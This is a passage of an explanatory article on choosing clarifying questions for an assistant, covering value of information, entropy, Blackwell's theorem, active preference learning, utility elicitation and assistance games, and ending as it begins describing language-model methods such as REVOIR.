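Van Rooij illustrates this with John, Mary and Sue, each of whom may or may not be sick. That makes eight possible worlds, and if they are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is actual is 3 bits. Either answer to "Is John sick?" leaves four worlds, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Van Rooij's paper mistakenly gives the gain as 2 bits. *Utility, informativity and protocols*, published under the spelling "van Rooy", gives the correct general formula. If knowing $H$ would also settle $Q$, the gain from asking $Q$ is the entropy of $Q$.

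This makes the gain easy to calculate for questions about the user's priority. "Is speed your priority?" yields 0.88 bits and "Is carbon your priority?" yields 0.72. "Did you take the bus last time?" needs the longer formula, because knowing someone's priority doesn't determine how they traveled. With the earlier probabilities, "yes" has a probability of 0.47, so the assistant is close to maximally uncertain about the answer, but the answer removes only 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the priority.

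An assistant that always asked the question with the most uncertain answer would choose the bus question over "Is price your priority?", which yields 0.97 bits. According to *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), observing whatever is most uncertain has been common practice, although this measures the value of information only indirectly.

A single answer can also increase uncertainty. If an assistant is 90% sure that a user prefers the train to the bus, and a reply brings this down to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Van Rooij points out that such a reply is still relevant, since the assistant learns that the decision is riskier than it looked. But a question can never increase uncertainty on average over all its possible answers, a result known as Shannon's inequality.

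### From information to decisions

Measuring a question's worth in bits ignores what is at stake. Van Rooij gives the example of a pilot who has to decide whether to drop a bomb that might start a world war. The pilot shouldn't decide by considering only which outcome is most likely.

The value of information brings in the utilities. It compares the best the assistant can expect after hearing the answer with the best it can expect now:

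$$VOI(Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q) \max_a EU(a \mid q) \; - \; \max_a EU(a)$$

Here $EU(a \mid q)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ after the answer $q$. If the assistant asks nothing, it books the train, which has an expected utility of 6.3. Suppose it first asks "Is speed your priority?"

1. With probability 0.3 the user says "yes". The assistant books the plane, which has a utility of 10.
2. With probability 0.7 the user says "no". The bus now has an expected utility of about 7.43 and the train about 6.43, so the assistant books the bus.
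3. The average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.43 = 8.2, which is 1.9 more than 6.3.

So the question is worth 1.9. Van Rooij shows that we always get the same result by averaging the utility gained from changing the original plan after each answer, weighted by the answer's probability. After "yes", switching from the train to the plane gains 10 − 6 = 4. After "no", switching from the train to the bus gains 7.43 − 6.43 = 1. The average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. This method makes clear that a question has no value unless at least one answer would change what the assistant does.

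"Is carbon your priority?" fails that test. The train is best whether the user says "yes" or "no". After a "no", its expected utility is about 5.4, compared with 5.0 for the bus and 4.8 for the plane. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though it removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty and meets Wiśniewski's usefulness condition for erotetic implication, because both of its answers narrow down the user's priority.

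| Question | Information gain about the priority (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What is your priority? | 1.85 | 3.2 |
| Is price your priority? | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| Is speed your priority? | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| Is carbon your priority? | 0.72 | 0 |
| Is it true that you have no particular priority? | 0.47 | 0 |
| Did you take the bus last time? | 0.28 | 0.9 |

The bus question has the lowest information gain in the table and is the only one that fails the usefulness condition. It is still worth more than the two questions above it, because a "yes" answer would make the assistant switch from the train to the bus.

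A question can be valuable even if its answer gives no information about which action is best. In van Rooij's example, John is in love with Mary and is deciding whether to go to a party. Going is the better choice exactly when Mary will be there, which has a probability of 1/2. If she is there, going has a utility of 12 if she returns his interest and 2 if she turns him down, while staying home has a utility of 0. If she isn't there, going has a utility of 0 and staying home has a utility of 8. John would stay home, for an expected utility of 4 compared with 3.5 for going.

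Now suppose he could find out whether she would return his interest, and that this is independent of whether she will attend. The probability that going is the better choice stays at 1/2 whatever he learns, so the information gain is 0 bits. But if she would return his interest, going has an expected utility of 6, and he should go. The question is worth 1 in expected utility because he would learn how much he stands to gain by going.

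The value also depends on which actions are available. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer a window seat or an aisle seat, whatever their travel priority. "Window or aisle?" then yields a full bit about what the user wants, more than any of the yes-no questions in the table. But if no carrier lets passengers choose their seats, the answer can't change the booking, so the question has no value.

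### When bits are the right measure

The two measures agree in some situations. Van Rooij describes one that Joseph Sneed analyzed in 1967, in which someone has to find out exactly which possibility is true and pays a fixed fee for each question. Only the number of questions then matters, and entropy is a good estimate of that number. Finding out the user's priority by asking about price, then speed, then carbon takes an average of 1.9 yes-no questions, and the entropy was 1.85. In general, the average number of yes-no questions the best plan needs is at least the entropy and less than the entropy plus one.

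Van Rooy describes another case, which José Bernardo analyzed in 1979. A weather forecaster announces a probability for each kind of weather, and we want to pay the forecaster in a way that encourages honesty. If there are more than two possible outcomes, and the payment may depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the payment has to be based on the logarithm of that probability. The value of a question to the forecaster is then proportional to its expected information gain.

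An assistant that only reports how likely each preference is resembles the forecaster, so it can reasonably choose questions by how many bits of information they provide. This method doesn't suit the booking assistant, because some of its mistakes are much worse than others.

### Questions that are better for every decision

So far, the value of each question has depended on one table of utilities. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, one can instead look for an ordering that holds for all decision problems. The statistician David Blackwell studied this ordering for experiments in the early 1950s. Van Rooij takes the version for questions from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who proved it in 1972 as a special case of Blackwell's theorem:

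$$Q \models Q' \iff VOI_D(Q) \geq VOI_D(Q') \text{ for every decision problem } D$$

The left side is entailment between questions, which holds when every cell of $Q$ lies inside a cell of $Q'$. So one partition is at least as fine as another exactly when it is worth at least as much in every decision.

The direction from left to right is the easier one. "What is your priority?" entails "Is speed your priority?" An assistant that hears the more detailed answer can always ignore the extra detail and act as it would have acted on the simpler one, so it can't expect to do worse. It may do better. After "not speed", it has to choose one booking for everyone who is left, but after the detailed answer it can book the bus for users who care about price and the train for the others. Linglib's *Partition Lattice*, part of a library that states theories of language in a form the proof checker Lean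 can verify, reduces the proof to one inequality:

$$\max_a \sum_i f_i(a) \leq \sum_i \max_a f_i(a)$$

Here $f_i(a)$ is case $i$'s contribution to the expected utility of action $a$. Choosing one action for all cases is never better than choosing the best action for each.

It follows that a free question never has negative value, since any question is at least as fine as not asking. Van Rooij credits I. J. Good with an explicit proof in 1966, and notes that Brian Skyrms traced the result to an unpublished manuscript by Frank Ramsey. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the result for sets of observations with much the same argument. Someone who gets new information can still take whatever action they would have taken without it.

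For the other direction, suppose $Q$ is not at least as fine as $Q'$. Then there must be two worlds that $Q$ leaves together and $Q'$ separates. We can now invent a decision problem in which $Q'$ is worth more:

1. Make the two worlds equally likely, and give every other world a probability of 0.
2. Offer two actions. One has a utility of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the other has the reverse.
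3. Someone who asks $Q'$ learns which world is actual and gets 1. Someone who asks $Q$ still has to guess and expects 1/2.

So if $Q$ is worth at least as much in every decision problem, it must be at least as fine.

When neither of two questions entails the other, each is better for some decision. For booking the trip, the speed question is worth 1.9 and the carbon question is worth nothing. Suppose instead that the assistant is deciding whether to offer the user a carbon offset, and gets a utility of 1 if it makes the offer to a user whose priority is carbon or makes no offer to any other user. Without asking, it should make no offer, and will be right with a probability of 0.8. Asking the carbon question raises this probability to 1. The speed question is worthless here, because most users who answer "no" to it don't have carbon as their priority either, so the assistant would still make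 no offer.

Van Rooij concludes that entailment between questions compares their usefulness without reference to any particular decision. An assistant that knows nothing about the decision can therefore use logic to discard a question in favor of a finer one that takes no more effort to ask. But it needs to know what the decision is to choose between the speed question and the carbon question.

The theorem for partitions also depends on some assumptions:

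- **Questions are free.** If a finer question takes longer to answer, the extra effort may outweigh the benefit.
- **Answers are true and complete.** A user with no priority who says "price" to be helpful puts the assistant in the wrong cell.
- **Utilities are fixed.** London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but treats options and values as given. They prove a similar theorem for people who refine their values.

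Blackwell's general theorem relaxes the second assumption by allowing answers that are only probably right, as long as the person asking knows the probabilities. One question is worth at least as much as another in every decision exactly when someone could imitate the second question's answers using only the first question's answers and some randomness. Blackwell called this imitation garbling.

For example, someone who knew only a user's priority could imitate the answers to "Did you take the bus last time?" by saying "yes" with a probability of 0.8 if the priority was price. If the decision depends only on the priority, the bus question can therefore never be worth more than "What is your priority?"

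### Why one example can be enough

In an example from Groenendijk and Stokhof, a tourist who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper needs to hear of only one shop. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, Van Rooy derives this from the tourist's decision problem. A complete list is usually at least as valuable as a single example. When the two are equally valuable, the question calls for only one example, because that takes less effort to give.

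In van Rooy's version, a tourist wants a newspaper, and finding one has a utility of 2. There may be a shop to the north, a shop to the south, or both, and each case has a probability of 1/3. If the tourist sets off without asking, the expected utility is 4/3. Hearing about one shop raises it to 2, as does hearing the complete list, so each answer is worth 2/3.

The dinner example shows how a question's worth changes with the decision. There is a 0.3 probability that the user likes both dishes, 0.3 that they like only the curry, 0.3 that they like only the noodles, and 0.1 that they like neither. When choosing dinner for tonight, a dish the user likes has a utility of 1. When choosing a weekly menu, each dish on the menu adds 1 to the utility if the user likes it and subtracts 1 if they don't. A user who likes both dishes is equally likely to name either one when asked for an example of a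 dish they like.

| Decision | Without asking | After one example | After a complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to order tonight | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What to put on a weekly menu | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

So the assistant should ask for one example tonight and for the complete list when it plans the menu.

Linglib's *Van Rooy (2003)* states the general principle. Suppose that, after every possible answer, some action is at least as good as any other in all the remaining worlds. Then a more detailed answer can't add value, because the assistant will already do the best thing whichever of those worlds is actual. This also explains why "Where do you live?" calls for different amounts of detail. A city is usually enough for booking a train, but a courier needs the street and number.

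An assistant can use the principle to shorten a list of options. The train is the best booking both for users who care about carbon and for those with no priority, so the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart. "Is your priority price, speed, or neither?" yields 1.57 bits, compared with 1.85 for the question with four answers, but both questions are worth 3.2.

Calculating the value of a single example requires an estimate of how people choose which example to give. Van Rooy represents this with a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each answer in each world. An assistant that leaves out this function can do worse by asking than by not asking. Suppose the assistant can buy a large platter of both dishes, with a utility of 3 if the user likes both and −2 otherwise. If the assistant doesn't ask, buying the platter has an expected utility of −0.5, so the assistant shouldn't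 buy it.

Now the assistant asks what would be fine tonight, and the user says "the curry". A naive assistant rules out "only noodles" and "neither", concludes that the user likes both dishes with probability 1/2, and buys the platter. It would also have arrived at 1/2 if the user had said "the noodles". It can't be right to reach 1/2 in both cases, because learning that the user likes at least one dish raises the probability only from 0.3 to 1/3, and hearing which dish they name can't raise it further in both cases. People who like both dishes name the curry only half the time, so the correct probability after "the curry" is 1/3, and the platter is still a bad purchase. On average, asking leaves the naive assistant 0.3 worse off.

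Van Rooy discusses the economist John Geanakoplos's result that information can harm people who take it at face value. This result doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) note in *Value of Partial Information* that Blackwell's analysis applies to people who maximize expected utility and know how their information comes about.

### What the person answering knows

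Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, objects that these measures of a question's worth treat the person who answers like an experiment. The result of an experiment, such as whether a geologist finds oil, doesn't depend on what the geologist will do next, but a person usually answers in order to help.

Benz's objection is clearest for single answers. Suppose a tourist thinks the station probably has Italian newspapers and plans to go there. "They have them at the station" is a good answer, but van Rooij's measure gives it no value because it doesn't change the plan. Van Rooij also uses a second measure, which compares the tourist's expected utility before and after the answer and so gives credit for good news. Benz shows that this measure can favor misleading answers. If a shop has received British newspapers and no Italian ones, "That shop has just had a delivery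 of foreign newspapers" is true and raises the tourist's expected utility, but sends the tourist to the wrong place.

Benz instead proposes that the answerer predict what the tourist will do after each true reply, then choose the reply that leads to the best result given everything the answerer knows. This is better advice for choosing an answer, but it doesn't change the value of a question, because van Rooy proves that both measures of an answer give the same average over all the answers.

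Benz's model, however, casts doubt on the assumption that users answer only what the assistant asks. In the model, a fully cooperative person who knows the questioner's goal gives the most useful reply whatever the question was, so a question's value no longer depends on its wording. Benz avoids this result by letting the question help determine the goal. In the trip example, "Is carbon your priority?" is worth nothing if users reply only "yes" or "no". If every user who said "no" also named their actual priority, it would be worth 3.2, as much as asking about the priority directly. An assistant can encourage such replies by explaining why it is asking, but it would be unwise to rely on them when calculating a question's value.

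### Looking more than one question ahead

The carbon question is worth nothing when asked first, because the assistant already plans to book the train. If the assistant asks about speed first and the user says "no", it plans to book the bus instead. If it then asks about carbon and the user says "yes", it switches back to the train and gains 4. The two questions together are worth 2.7, compared with 1.9 for the speed question alone.

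An assistant that scored its questions once and deleted the worthless ones would therefore lose some that become useful later. It can avoid this by rescoring them after every reply, but that doesn't help if every question looks worthless at the start. Suppose the assistant can ask only "Is carbon your priority?" and "Is it true that you have no particular priority?" Each is worth 0 alone. If the user says "no" to both, only price and speed are left, and the bus scores slightly higher than the train, about 5.7 to 5.4. So the pair is worth 0.2, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will miss this.

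*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example in which someone has to choose between an item whose value they know and one whose value they can only measure roughly. A single measurement is too unreliable to be worth taking, so a one-step rule picks the known item without measuring, even though several measurements in a row would be worth taking. An assistant may face the same problem when it asks people to rate things, because one rating reveals little and ten might reveal a clear pattern.

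Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that designers use one-step rules anyway because choosing the best next test properly means considering every possible sequence of tests, and there are usually too many. They propose an approximation that uses the statistical regularities of large samples. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) gives efficient exact methods for variables linked in a chain, and proves that the general problem is NP^PP-hard, so an efficient method for it is unlikely to exist. That difficulty doesn't matter for a booking assistant with four preference states, but it would for one that tracked dozens of interacting preferences.

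The same paper distinguishes choosing a fixed set of observations in advance from choosing each one based on earlier results. A form that asks every user about both price and speed takes two questions. A conversation that asks about speed only if price isn't the priority leads to the same bookings with an average of 1.6 questions.

### Costs and the decision to stop

Once questions have costs, the assistant should ask another only if some plan for continuing is worth more than it costs. Let $V(P)$ be the best expected utility it can achieve when its current probabilities are $P$, and let $c(Q)$ be the cost of asking $Q$. Then

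$$V(P) = \max \left\{ \max_a EU(a), \; \max_Q \left[ \sum_{q \in Q} P(q)\,V(P_q) - c(Q) \right] \right\}$$

where $P_q$ stands for the probabilities after the answer $q$. The first term is the result of acting now. The second is the result of asking the best question and continuing sensibly afterwards. The assistant should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second.

Suppose it asks yes-no questions about one priority at a time, and each costs the user 1 unit of utility in time and attention. The best plan starts with price:

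1. If price is the priority, book the bus. No further answer could improve on a utility of 10.
2. If it isn't, the train has an expected utility of about 7.2. Asking about speed would raise this to about 9.2, which is worth the cost of 1, so ask.
3. If speed is the priority, book the plane. If not, book the train and stop.

The expected utility of the bookings is 9.5, and asking questions lowers this by 1.6 on average, which leaves 7.9. This is better than booking the train straight away, which gives 6.3. If each question lowered utility by more than 2, the assistant should book the train without asking anything.

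A single question with the options "price", "speed" and "neither" would lead to the same bookings. It would be the better choice if the user's effort in reading and answering it were less than 1.6. The calculation depends on such estimates of effort, which the assistant has to express in the same units as the value of a trip.

In the last step of the plan, the assistant stops asking questions before it has determined whether the user cares about carbon or has no priority. The remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits, slightly more than it eliminated at the beginning by asking about speed. A rule that required low uncertainty before acting would make the user answer another question, even though the answer couldn't affect the booking.

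## Choosing comparisons in active preference learning

The trip questions asked users to name their priority, but people can't always put a preference into words, let alone numbers. They can often say which of two options they like better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program learn how people wanted a simulated car to drive by showing them pairs of maneuvers and asking which they preferred. The program chose each pair so that it could learn from fewer answers, an approach known as active preference learning. Its rule for choosing pairs, called volume removal, had a flaw that became clear later.

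### The learning loop

In this literature, a reward function assigns a number to each option, like one column of the trip table. The program begins with a probability for each reward function the person might have, then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a pair of options and ask which one the person prefers.
2. Work out how likely the reply was under each reward function.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

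A robot's options are trajectories, which are sequences of movements. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe each trajectory $x$ by a list of features $\Phi(x)$, which might include its speed and its distance from obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$R_\omega(x) = \omega \cdot \Phi(x)$$

Here $\omega$ is the list of weights, which the program has to learn.

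People sometimes choose the option with the lower reward, especially when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry rule allows for this by making the choice depend on the difference between the rewards:

$$P(A \mid \omega) = \frac{e^{R_\omega(A)}}{e^{R_\omega(A)} + e^{R_\omega(B)}}$$

If the options are equally good, the person chooses each with probability 1/2. If $A$ is one point better, they choose it 73% of the time, and 99.3% of the time if it is five points better. After the person chooses $A$, the new probability of each reward function is proportional to its old probability times $P(A \mid \omega)$.

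The trip example needs no features, because it has only four reward functions, one for each preference state. Suppose the assistant asks the user to choose between the bus and the train. Someone who cares most about price will almost certainly choose the bus, and everyone else will almost certainly choose the train. If the user chooses the bus, the probability that price is their priority rises from 0.4 to 0.99.

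Finding the best sequence of comparisons is usually too hard, as it is with other kinds of question, so programs choose one comparison at a time. At each step they score the candidates and pick the one with the best score.

### Comparing an option with itself

Volume removal scores a comparison by how much probability the reply is expected to remove. Before the program rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, a reply $q$ leaves each reward function with a share $P(q \mid \omega)$ of its old probability. In total, $P(q)$ is left and $1 - P(q)$ is gone. The average over the possible replies is

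$$VR(Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} P(q)\,(1 - P(q)) = 1 - \sum_{q \in Q} P(q)^2$$

With two possible replies, a comparison gets the highest score, 1/2, when both replies are equally likely. Showing the same option twice makes them equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no comparison scores higher than this degenerate query, although the reply reveals nothing about what the person wants.

The table scores four comparisons for the trip using the Bradley-Terry rule. The last two columns show expected information gain and value of information, the measures from the previous section.

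| Options shown | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus and the same bus | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus and train | 0.48 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| Bus and plane | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Train and plane | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.7 |

Volume removal puts the useless comparison first and the other three in the right order. Earlier researchers had found that the method worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain this by saying that the programs that searched for the highest-scoring pair often failed to find it, and the pairs they found instead were more informative.

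Even when the options differ, volume removal can favor pairs that are hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that needs to learn how fast a person wants it to move, and treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but hardly anyone could give one reliably.

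### Why information gain leads to easier questions

A reply can be hard to predict because the program doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can barely choose. Volume removal treats these two cases alike. Information gain separates them, as we can see by writing it in another form:

$$EIG(Q) = E(Q) - \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,E_\omega(Q)$$

$E(Q)$ is the program's uncertainty about the user's reply. $E_\omega(Q)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's reward function were known, so it measures how random the user's choice is. For two identical buses, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. For the bus and the train, the gain is 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91 bits. "Bus or plane?" has a slightly lower gain, mainly because a user with no priority gets no reward from either option and has to pick at random.

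Bıyık and colleagues used simulated users to compare the two rules on four robot tasks, and the robot learned faster with information gain on all of them. They then tested 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from those questions.

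The study put volume removal at a disadvantage because participants had to choose one of the two options. With an "About Equal" button, volume removal no longer gives identical options the best possible score. Bıyık and colleagues model the button with a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference a person can notice. When $\delta = 1$, someone who sees two equally good options presses the button 46% of the time and chooses each option 27% of the time. In simulations, a follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), found that the button helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still learned faster. The button also reduced the number of wrong answers, which supports the earlier case against forced choices.

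### Would the logic have caught the mistake?

Erotetic implication rules out the degenerate query without using probabilities. "Which do you prefer, this bus or the same bus?" presupposes a strict preference between an option and itself, which is impossible, so the question can't be sound. "Which of these will you click on?" has a true answer, but it fails the usefulness condition because neither click narrows down the user's priority.

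Taken literally, however, the usefulness condition excludes every comparison, even "Bus or train?", the best in the table, so it can't be used to separate good comparisons from bad ones. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, every user has some chance of choosing either option, so no reply rules out any preference state.

A designer can avoid this problem by applying the logical test as if people never made mistakes. "Bus or train?" then passes, because the answer "bus" leaves only price and "train" leaves the other three states. "Bus or plane?" fails the soundness condition because a user with no priority has no strict preference between them, but it passes once the designer adds an "About Equal" button. "4.9 or 5.1 meters per second?" also passes, since a perfectly accurate person could answer it. The test is an easy way to remove degenerate queries and find missing buttons, but it can't detect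 a question that is merely too hard.

### Learning enough to decide

A program that maximizes information gain tries to learn the whole reward function, which may be far more than a decision requires. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, took a different approach to advising pregnant women about prenatal tests. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but increase the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how each woman values the 108 possible outcomes in the model.

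Utility elicitation means finding out a person's utilities by asking them questions. The standard method offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the outcome's utility is the $p$ at which the person has no preference between the two. An interviewer normally changes $p$ until the person's choice changes, then starts again with the next outcome. Doing this for every outcome could take hours.

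Chajewska and colleagues' program starts with a probability distribution estimated from other women's utilities. It then asks whether an outcome's utility is above or below a threshold, choosing the outcome and threshold that maximize the value of information. Chajewska and colleagues prove that when utilities are independent of each other, the best threshold is always one at which two strategies are equally good. In the trip example, suppose the assistant is unsure only about how good the train is for a user who cares about price. The train and the bus tie if this utility is 2.25, so the assistant should ask whether it is above or below 2.25.

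The program stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation falls below a threshold. In tests using the utilities of 51 women, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one, depending on the mother's age. The average loss in utility was at most 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.015 with the strict one. In the worst case, though, the loose threshold led to a loss of 0.28, a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, so the program can make a bad recommendation for someone with unusual values even when its average loss is low.

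The questions also tended to be easy. People make the most mistakes when $p$ is close to the point where they are indifferent, and the program's questions were on average 0.21 away from that point. Choosing questions by their value of information led the program to avoid many of the hardest ones, even though that value has no explicit term for ease here.

An assistant can also use the value of information to choose comparisons. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier showed in 2010 that, if people choose without mistakes, the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend. If the assistant asks the user to choose between the train and the plane, its best booking is the bus if the user chooses the train, and the plane if the user chooses the plane. Asking about the bus and the plane instead would serve the user at least as well, because the user would choose directly between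 those two bookings. For the trip, the best pair both to ask about and to recommend is the bus and the train.

### When to stop comparing

Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty in bits and stop when every question's information gain is less than its penalty. Their proof that this rule is optimal considers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. The rule can stop too early if each question may depend on the previous answer.

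Suppose a user is going to one of 32 equally likely hotels, eight in each of four cities. The assistant can ask "Which city?", or it can name a city and ask which hotel there, if any, the user is going to. Each question carries a penalty of 2.2 bits. The city question yields 2 bits and a hotel question about 1.6, so the rule stops without asking either. But if the assistant asked for the city and then for the hotel there, the second question would yield another 3 bits, for a total of 5 bits against a combined penalty of 4.4.

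Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, stop on the basis of the decision instead. They call their problem decision region determination. A decision region is the set of hypotheses under which a particular decision would succeed, and the program can stop when every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out lies in one region:

$$V \subseteq r \quad \text{for some decision region } r$$

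Here $V$ is the set of remaining hypotheses. Regions can overlap because several decisions may suit the same person. If someone would be happy with any horror movie, for example, the program doesn't need to keep asking questions until it identifies a single title.

In the dinner example, the regions are the overlapping alternatives of "What would be fine tonight?" If the assistant asks about the curry first and the user likes it, the assistant can order it and stop. With the earlier probabilities, this approach takes 1.4 yes-no questions on average, while finding out exactly which dishes the user likes always takes two.

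This stopping rule is the same as Ciardelli's condition for settling a question. A plan that meets this condition for every possible user resembles one of Wiśniewski's search scenarios.

Erotetic implication fits the setting of Javdani and colleagues better than it fits Bradley-Terry choices, because they assume each hypothesis determines the reply to every question. If the hypotheses disagree about a reply, any reply rules some of them out. But the logic still doesn't rank the questions that meet its conditions.

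Javdani and colleagues' algorithm lists small groups of hypotheses for which no single decision suits them all, then chooses the question expected to break up the most groups, weighted by probability. Checking only pairs of hypotheses would miss some of these groups. Suppose one possible user likes curry and noodles, another likes noodles and soup, and a third likes soup and curry. Any two have a dish in common, but no dish suits all three, so the assistant still has something to ask.

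The algorithm is guaranteed to ask, on average, at most $k \ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times the lowest possible average number of questions, where $k$ is the size of the groups and $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. In the dinner example, this bound is almost eight times the minimum, which is no help when two questions reveal everything. The guarantee is more useful for problems with so many possible questions that nobody can calculate the best plan.

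### Asking as a way of helping

So far, the program has asked its questions before acting. In an assistance game, it can ask while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know the reward function at the start. The robot can learn about it by asking or by watching what the person does. Asking is one of the robot's possible actions, and the robot should ask if doing so leads to a better result for the person.

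Rohin Shah, who wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* with several colleagues, compared this approach on the podcast TalkRL with a system that has one module for learning the reward function and another for acting on it. The learning module has no information about what the system will do next, so it can't determine which parts of the reward function matter. A new household robot built this way might sensibly ask when you like to eat dinner, and then ask where you would want to hide if Martians invaded. Your answer would reveal something about your preferences, but the robot is unlikely ever to need it. An agent in an assistance game can predict this and postpone the question until an invasion is imminent.

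This is a good argument against learning preferences for their own sake, but it doesn't show that an assistant needs an assistance game to ask relevant questions. Chajewska and colleagues' program would also ignore the Martians, because it scores questions by how much they improve a particular decision. To choose relevant questions, a program needs some idea of the decisions ahead.

Shah's pie example is a stronger argument for combining learning with action. Alice wants a pie, but she is at work and the robot doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A system that has to learn the reward function before it acts can't follow this plan. The robot might not even have to ask, since it could see Alice collecting ingredients and fetch a mixing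 bowl.

Shah's argument is about ideal agents, and he acknowledges that computing their behavior is intractable. The robot would have to keep track of every reward function Alice might have and plan for everything it might learn. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, far too many to list. In a coding task, a goal could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have since adapted assistance games to conversations with language models.

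Watching someone can replace a question only if the assistant knows how to interpret what it sees. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. To interpret a move correctly, the robot needs to know the person's whole strategy. If the person places blocks in a random order, the robot learns nothing from seeing them place a block that belongs to both shapes. If the person starts with a block unique to their shape whenever there is one, the same move suggests that they are making a shape without a unique block. The Bradley-Terry rule makes a similar assumption about what people's choices mean, and the assistant will learn the wrong thing if that assumption is false.

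### What the loop takes for granted

The learning loop can only find preferences that its designer included. Suppose a user cares most about comfort, which isn't one of the four preference states, and chooses the train over both the bus and the plane. After these two answers, the probability that the priority is low carbon rises from 0.2 to 0.65. The assistant correctly books the train, but next time it might choose an uncomfortable night coach because of its low emissions. The user can't mention comfort because the interface has only two buttons.

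Robots can learn reward functions from demonstrations, but people may neglect an important feature when a task is mentally or physically demanding, which leaves the robot unsure how much that feature matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses targeted explanations from people to correct the reward function. These explanations let people say what they care about in a way that demonstrations and choices between two trajectories do not.

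Designers also decide in advance which replies count as answers. Someone might press "About Equal" because they can't rank two options that are good in very different ways. The program will then treat the options as having nearly the same reward. The logic allows "I can't rank them" as an answer, but it doesn't specify how the assistant should use that answer to update its probabilities.

The standard loop also assumes that the person has one reward function throughout. To encourage consistent answers, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features before the comparisons. This makes sense for comparing two selection rules, but the study therefore can't show how well either rule works for people who haven't made up their minds. Chajewska and colleagues note that different ways of eliciting utilities produce very different results for the same person.

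*Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes a simple assistance game for people who are still learning what they like. The person learns each action's distribution of rewards by trying it. Someone who takes the bus for the first time may just want to find out what it's like, so an assistant shouldn't assume that they prefer it to the train.

Preferences can also change after people have formed them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. They measure success by how far the person and assistant fall short of the best joint strategy in hindsight. The assistant sees only what the person does, and the person's preferences can differ from one round to the next. But the algorithms' guarantees apply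 when the preferences for every round are fixed before the game begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in the adaptive setting, where preferences aren't fixed in advance.

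## Language models that decide whether and what to ask

A user who cares about comfort can say so to a language model, even if no designer listed comfort as a preference. The model can also write its own questions. An assistant therefore no longer needs the fixed features and buttons of the learning loop, but the value of a question becomes harder to calculate. The formula averages over preference states and possible answers, and nobody can list everything a person might want or type. Some researchers have the model draw up a short list of possibilities and calculate with that. Others train the model on many conversations until it asks useful questions without calculating their value.

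### Valuing a question written in words

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take the calculating approach with a method called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. Suppose a user asks "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" There is a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and a 1973 television film, each with a different actor. REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model writes a few hypotheses about what the user means, here one for each version.
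2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the ratings so that they add up to 1. Say the results are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the remake and 0.1 for the television film.
3. The model writes several candidate questions, such as "Which version do you mean?"
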